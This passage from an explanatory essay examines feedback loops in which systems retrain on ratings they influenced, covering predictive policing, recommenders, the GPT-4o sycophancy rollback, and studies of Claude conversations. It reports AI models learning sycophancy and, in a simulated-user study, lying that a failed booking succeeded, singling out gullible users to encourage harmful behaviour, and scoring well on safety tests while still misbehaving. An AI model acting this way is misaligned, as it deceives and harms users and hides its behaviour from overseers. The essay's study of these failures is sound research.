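These difficulties support an objection to the idea of an uninfluenced baseline for values. Before the assistant arrived, the programmer had already taken her standards from sources such as her teachers, her first employer's style guide or whatever was fashionable when she learned to code. Calling those standards uninfluenced only means that this model didn't shape them, which is no reason to think they are better.

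Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story around an example can sometimes make the influence look welcome, even though every number stays the same. For example, an assistant might nag a programmer who hates writing tests into writing them, and a year later she would never work without them. Her ratings could be exactly those of Bob, −100 at first and +100 afterwards, yet many people would call this good teaching. So even a developer who knew all the ratings and how they change, which is much more than a real developer knows, couldn't tell from them which influence is legitimate.

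This is a strong objection to treating a baseline as the correct answer, but it applies to only part of what overseers judge. Whether the logout works doesn't depend on an overseer's upbringing. Suppose the developers run 300 randomly chosen approved drafts and wait ten minutes each time. They should find two or three failures if 0.87 per cent of drafts are faulty, and about twelve if 4 per cent are. In the fading model, the approval rate was almost identical in both cases. For qualities like this, developers can check outcomes instead of using a baseline, even if every available overseer has worked with the assistant.

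For matters of taste that have no such outcome, the developers have to decide whose standards to follow. Carroll and colleagues think an ideal rule may not exist, but note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

The objection also matters less for detecting influence than for correcting it. Developers can find out whether ratings depend on the deployed model by comparing its overseers with overseers influenced by something else, even if neither group is neutral. Suppose people are randomly assigned to two teams, one of which works with assistant A for a year and the other with assistant B. If the teams then rate the same unlabelled drafts differently, working with the assistants has changed how they judge, even if neither team's standards deserve to be the reference. The comparison would miss any habit that both assistants share, and assistants trained on much the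 same code may well share many.

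## What comes closest to this in real systems?

Many deployed systems learn from people's reactions to their own output, and a few have gone wrong in public. Four questions show how close such a case comes to an uninformative stable point:

1. Did the developers retrain the system on data it had influenced?
2. Did the loop settle?
3. Did the data stop tracking the target?
4. What exposed the problem?

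The clearest example of a settled loop that lost its target is a model of policing, where nobody rates anything.

### Patrols that follow the record

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens when the software learns from the records those patrols produce. The paper focuses on PredPol, which is used by police in Los Angeles and other cities. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes, where each one raises the chance of another nearby for a while. It learns only from recorded incidents. Residents report some of these, and officers discover others on patrol. Only the discovered incidents depend on where the software sent the officers.

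Their basic model has one officer, two areas (A and B) and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. A day goes like this:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the area of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

The mix of balls represents the trained model, and adding a ball represents retraining. The officer is perfectly reliable, in that the chance of discovering a crime on a visit equals the area's true crime rate, $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$. The aim is to divide patrols between the areas in proportion to crime.

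If $x$ is the share of red balls, the next ball added is red with probability

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A+(1-x)\lambda_B}.$$

When both areas have the same crime rate, this equals $x$. New records then arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, so nothing pulls the mix towards the correct answer of half and half. The mix still settles, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up, but where it settles depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red balls from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 90 red balls and 10 black ones, the officer eventually spends about nine days in ten in area A, although the two areas are identical. This resembles the case in Hardt's formula where there is no stable signal and every model is a stable point.

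If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets nearly every patrol. Suppose the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. If patrols start evenly split, about 52 per cent of new records come from B, which is also its fair share of patrols. But those records send patrols to B more often, which produces even more records there. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100 per cent with probability 1.

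This result describes what happens in the limit of infinitely many records, and a small difference in crime takes a very long time to have its full effect. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B needs roughly three trillion more records to reach 90 per cent of the balls. If B had twice as much crime as A, it would need about 9,000. Software that discards old records reaches that share sooner, because each new record is a larger part of what remains.

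### The Oakland simulation

Ensign and colleagues took realistic numbers from data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for Oakland, California. The data included police records of past incidents and a separate estimate of drug use, based on a national health survey. The area with the most records had 609 incidents, the next had 379, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use in the same three areas was about 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. The area with the most records had 87 times as many as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

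The researchers ran the urn 1,000 times for 1,000 days, comparing the most-recorded area with each of the others. Each ball had a 1 per cent chance each day of disappearing, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. When the urn contained only discovered incidents, it ended up sending every patrol to the most-recorded area in both comparisons. Drug use would have justified sending it 57 per cent of patrols in one comparison and 61 per cent in the other.

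Adding residents' reports, with the same weight as discoveries, greatly reduced the error but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues' theory puts the long-run shares at about 60 and 66 per cent. Data that the patrols don't influence can therefore keep such a loop fairly close to its target. However, the simulation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate wherever the police are, and the researchers suspect this makes the result look better than it would be in practice.

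### Throwing away records to correct the loop

They propose drawing a second ball after the officer discovers a crime, and adding the new record only if that ball has the other colour. A red ball then joins the urn with probability $x\lambda_A(1-x)$ and a black one with probability $(1-x)\lambda_B x$. The ratio of these probabilities is $\lambda_A:\lambda_B$ whatever the current mix, so the mix converges to the relative crime rates.

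For example, if the officer goes to area A nine days in ten, the urn leaves out nine tenths of the crimes discovered there and one tenth of those discovered in B. One could also keep every record but give less weight to those from areas the officer visits more often, a standard method in survey statistics.

The correction discards most of the data when patrols are very uneven. If the officer spends 99 days in 100 in area A, the urn uses the discoveries from only about 2 days in 100. If the officer never visits B, there is no data to correct with. The correction also relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues say it might fail otherwise.

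They then tested PredPol's own forecasting method in 300 simulated one-year runs, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the correction, its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not approach the right split. With it, they fluctuated around the right split. So the urn model settled on the wrong split, but the more realistic software did not clearly settle on any split within a year.

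In both simulations, the officers' judgement never changes, and every record they make is correct. The loop fails because it has no records from places nobody visits. An assistant has the same problem if its reviewers never see some kinds of draft. A software company could apply the same correction by giving more weight to ratings of rarely reviewed drafts, provided its reviewers judge the drafts for themselves.

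The police records alone could not have shown the error in Oakland. The health survey revealed it by measuring drug use regardless of where officers had been.

### Recommendations retrained on clicks

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products that a platform shows, are routinely retrained on users' reactions to what they recommend. They are probably the most common real example of this feedback loop, but there is little evidence about where it ends up.

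*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reviews only studies that tested a remedy for bias over several rounds of retraining, in a simulation or on live users. Of 347 papers screened, 24 qualified. The review cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods without updating the model. Such tests can miss later failures, because some remedies that work at first fail after many simulated rounds.

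Thirteen of the 24 studies measured only performance, often by how many users clicked on a suggestion, and tests on live users relied on such measures the most. But the system is also trained on clicks. If users have come to click on whatever the platform puts at the top, clicks can rise in a live test even though the suggestions are no better. Most of these studies therefore can't show whether the data still track what users value.

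### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed its own focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its chatbot on several reward signals at once, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it says user feedback can favour agreeable answers.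 This was an early assessment, and neither explanation includes figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the button signal caused.

Before the release, the model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. None of the checks that could have blocked a launch measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems.

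Expert testers who had spent time talking to the model were less happy with it than its good metrics would suggest, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the testers' vague unease.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

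By then, users were complaining publicly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder. Willison (2025), a software blogger, reported on 30 April that several journalists looking into the story had contacted him.

Users' ratings helped to hide the problem until their complaints exposed it. This may be because a single flattering answer is pleasant, and people notice the pattern only after seeing many answers or reading about other people's. Users could also compare the new model with the one they had used a week earlier. If OpenAI had made the same change through a year of small updates, users might have got used to it.

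The episode covers only about one round of the feedback loop. OpenAI trained on reactions to earlier versions of ChatGPT, released the result and withdrew it before another round. Nothing in OpenAI's explanations suggests that the model had changed what users wanted. An unchanging preference for agreement among users could explain what happened, so the case looks more like an ordinary Goodhart effect than a change in the overseers.

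### A loop run on simulated users

Running such a loop on real people until it settles would be expensive and, if it made the model harmful, unethical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead ran one on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by a language model, who gave a thumbs up or down to conversations they found especially good or bad. The researchers then trained the model on those labels and used the new version in the next round.

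They built four settings, and in each the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user confides in a chatbot therapist about, say, drug use | Encourage the behaviour if the user seemed to want that |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking had succeeded |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
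| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning harmful methods could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate honest advice higher than encouragement. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent gameable users. The model learned to recognise them from the background information, encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else suitable advice. It could tell them apart even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

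A developer could easily miss this. If the model turned every gameable user's thumbs down into a thumbs up, overall approval would rise by only 2 percentage points. Someone reading 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no gameable user. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

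Mixing ordinary safety data into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, whatever users thought of them, often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

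Williams and colleagues trained until average approval stopped rising. That is some evidence that the loop had settled, although a model can keep changing after its approval levels off. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a fixed weakness in the feedback, as happened with the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Because the simulated users followed the same rules throughout, it can't show that talking to the model for months changes what people reward.

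The simulation also has no real users. Williams and colleagues admit that their setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic, because the simulated users reliably enjoyed the harmful choice. They argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real people to give this kind of feedback. That seems reasonable, but the simulation doesn't show how large the minority is, or whether a deployed model would have enough information to recognise it.

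### Conversations that people rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give some evidence about real users. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, a risk that the conversation would give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or leave Claude making decisions that depend on the user's values.

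Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle but below 1 per cent for software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of conversations.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of risk and was similar across topics.

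When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average, but they gave far fewer when they had acted on Claude's suggestions or moral verdicts against their own values. Many in this second group said they regretted it, which probably explains the lower ratings. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then felt it didn't sound like them.

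Ratings from users who felt the consequences could correct the model in retraining. Users who had come to believe something false rated the conversation by that belief, so their approval gave the developers no warning. The model seems to have influenced the judgement behind these ratings, which is closer to an uninformative stable point than anything in the GPT-4o episode. But this happened in a small number of conversations, and the study doesn't follow the same people over time.

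### What would those ratings teach a model?

A reward model trained only on these thumbs would probably score validation highly, because conversations with more of it were rated better. Developers normally combine such ratings with other data, though, and Sharma and colleagues tested this case using a reward model that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and let the reward model choose the best answer from larger and larger samples.

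The share of disempowering answers changed little as the reward model had more answers to choose from. The reward model therefore didn't favor such answers as strongly as users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. This result is only a rough guide, because the prompts were artificial and the language model that graded the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

Over the period Sharma and colleagues studied, disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A feedback loop could produce this pattern if training on ratings made the model more validating and people came to expect validation. But users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate rose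 within those topics too. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause or trace the ratings into later training.

The comparison of ratings is limited because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, so it is unclear which answer prompted it. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a less affirming answer to the same question. People who ask Claude to confirm their beliefs may rate more generously than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet.

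### Has anyone observed the full loop?

No published study appears to document a case in which a model changed how people judge, its developers retrained it on the resulting ratings, and the process settled at a point where the ratings barely responded to quality. Mitchell and colleagues, writing in August 2026, don't measure such a case either. The relevant research is spread over several fields that use different terms, so an example may have gone unnoticed.

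Each of the cases above supplies part of what such a study would need:

| Case | Retrained on data it influenced? | Settled? | Did the data stop tracking the target? | What exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing urn | Yes, in a model | Yes | Yes, because unvisited areas produced no records | A health survey of drug use |
| Recommender systems | Yes, routinely | Seldom tested | Seldom tested | Simulations of many rounds |
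| GPT-4o update | Yes, about one round | No, OpenAI withdrew it | Partly; users' ratings seem to have favoured agreement | Public complaints, after testers' unease |
| Simulated users | Yes, in every round | Approval levelled off | Gameable users' ratings never tracked it | Researchers knew which users were gameable |
| Claude conversations | Not examined | Not examined | Partly; some misled users gave good ratings | Language models that classified the conversations |

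The last column shows that in every case, somebody had information from outside the ratings or records that the system learned from. If overseers had fully adopted a model's standards and nobody collected other evidence, there would be few complaints and no obvious reason to investigate. The lack of a reported example is therefore only weak evidence that such loops are rare.

Many loops may also never settle at a stable point. The theory assumes that developers repeat the same procedure until nothing changes, but they also change the reward signals, the base model and the raters. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, each combining many separate adjustments to training. The ratings could still lose information even if such a system never settles. Products that retrain automatically every few hours or days on what users accept follow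 the theory more closely, so they are a more likely place to find a settled loop.
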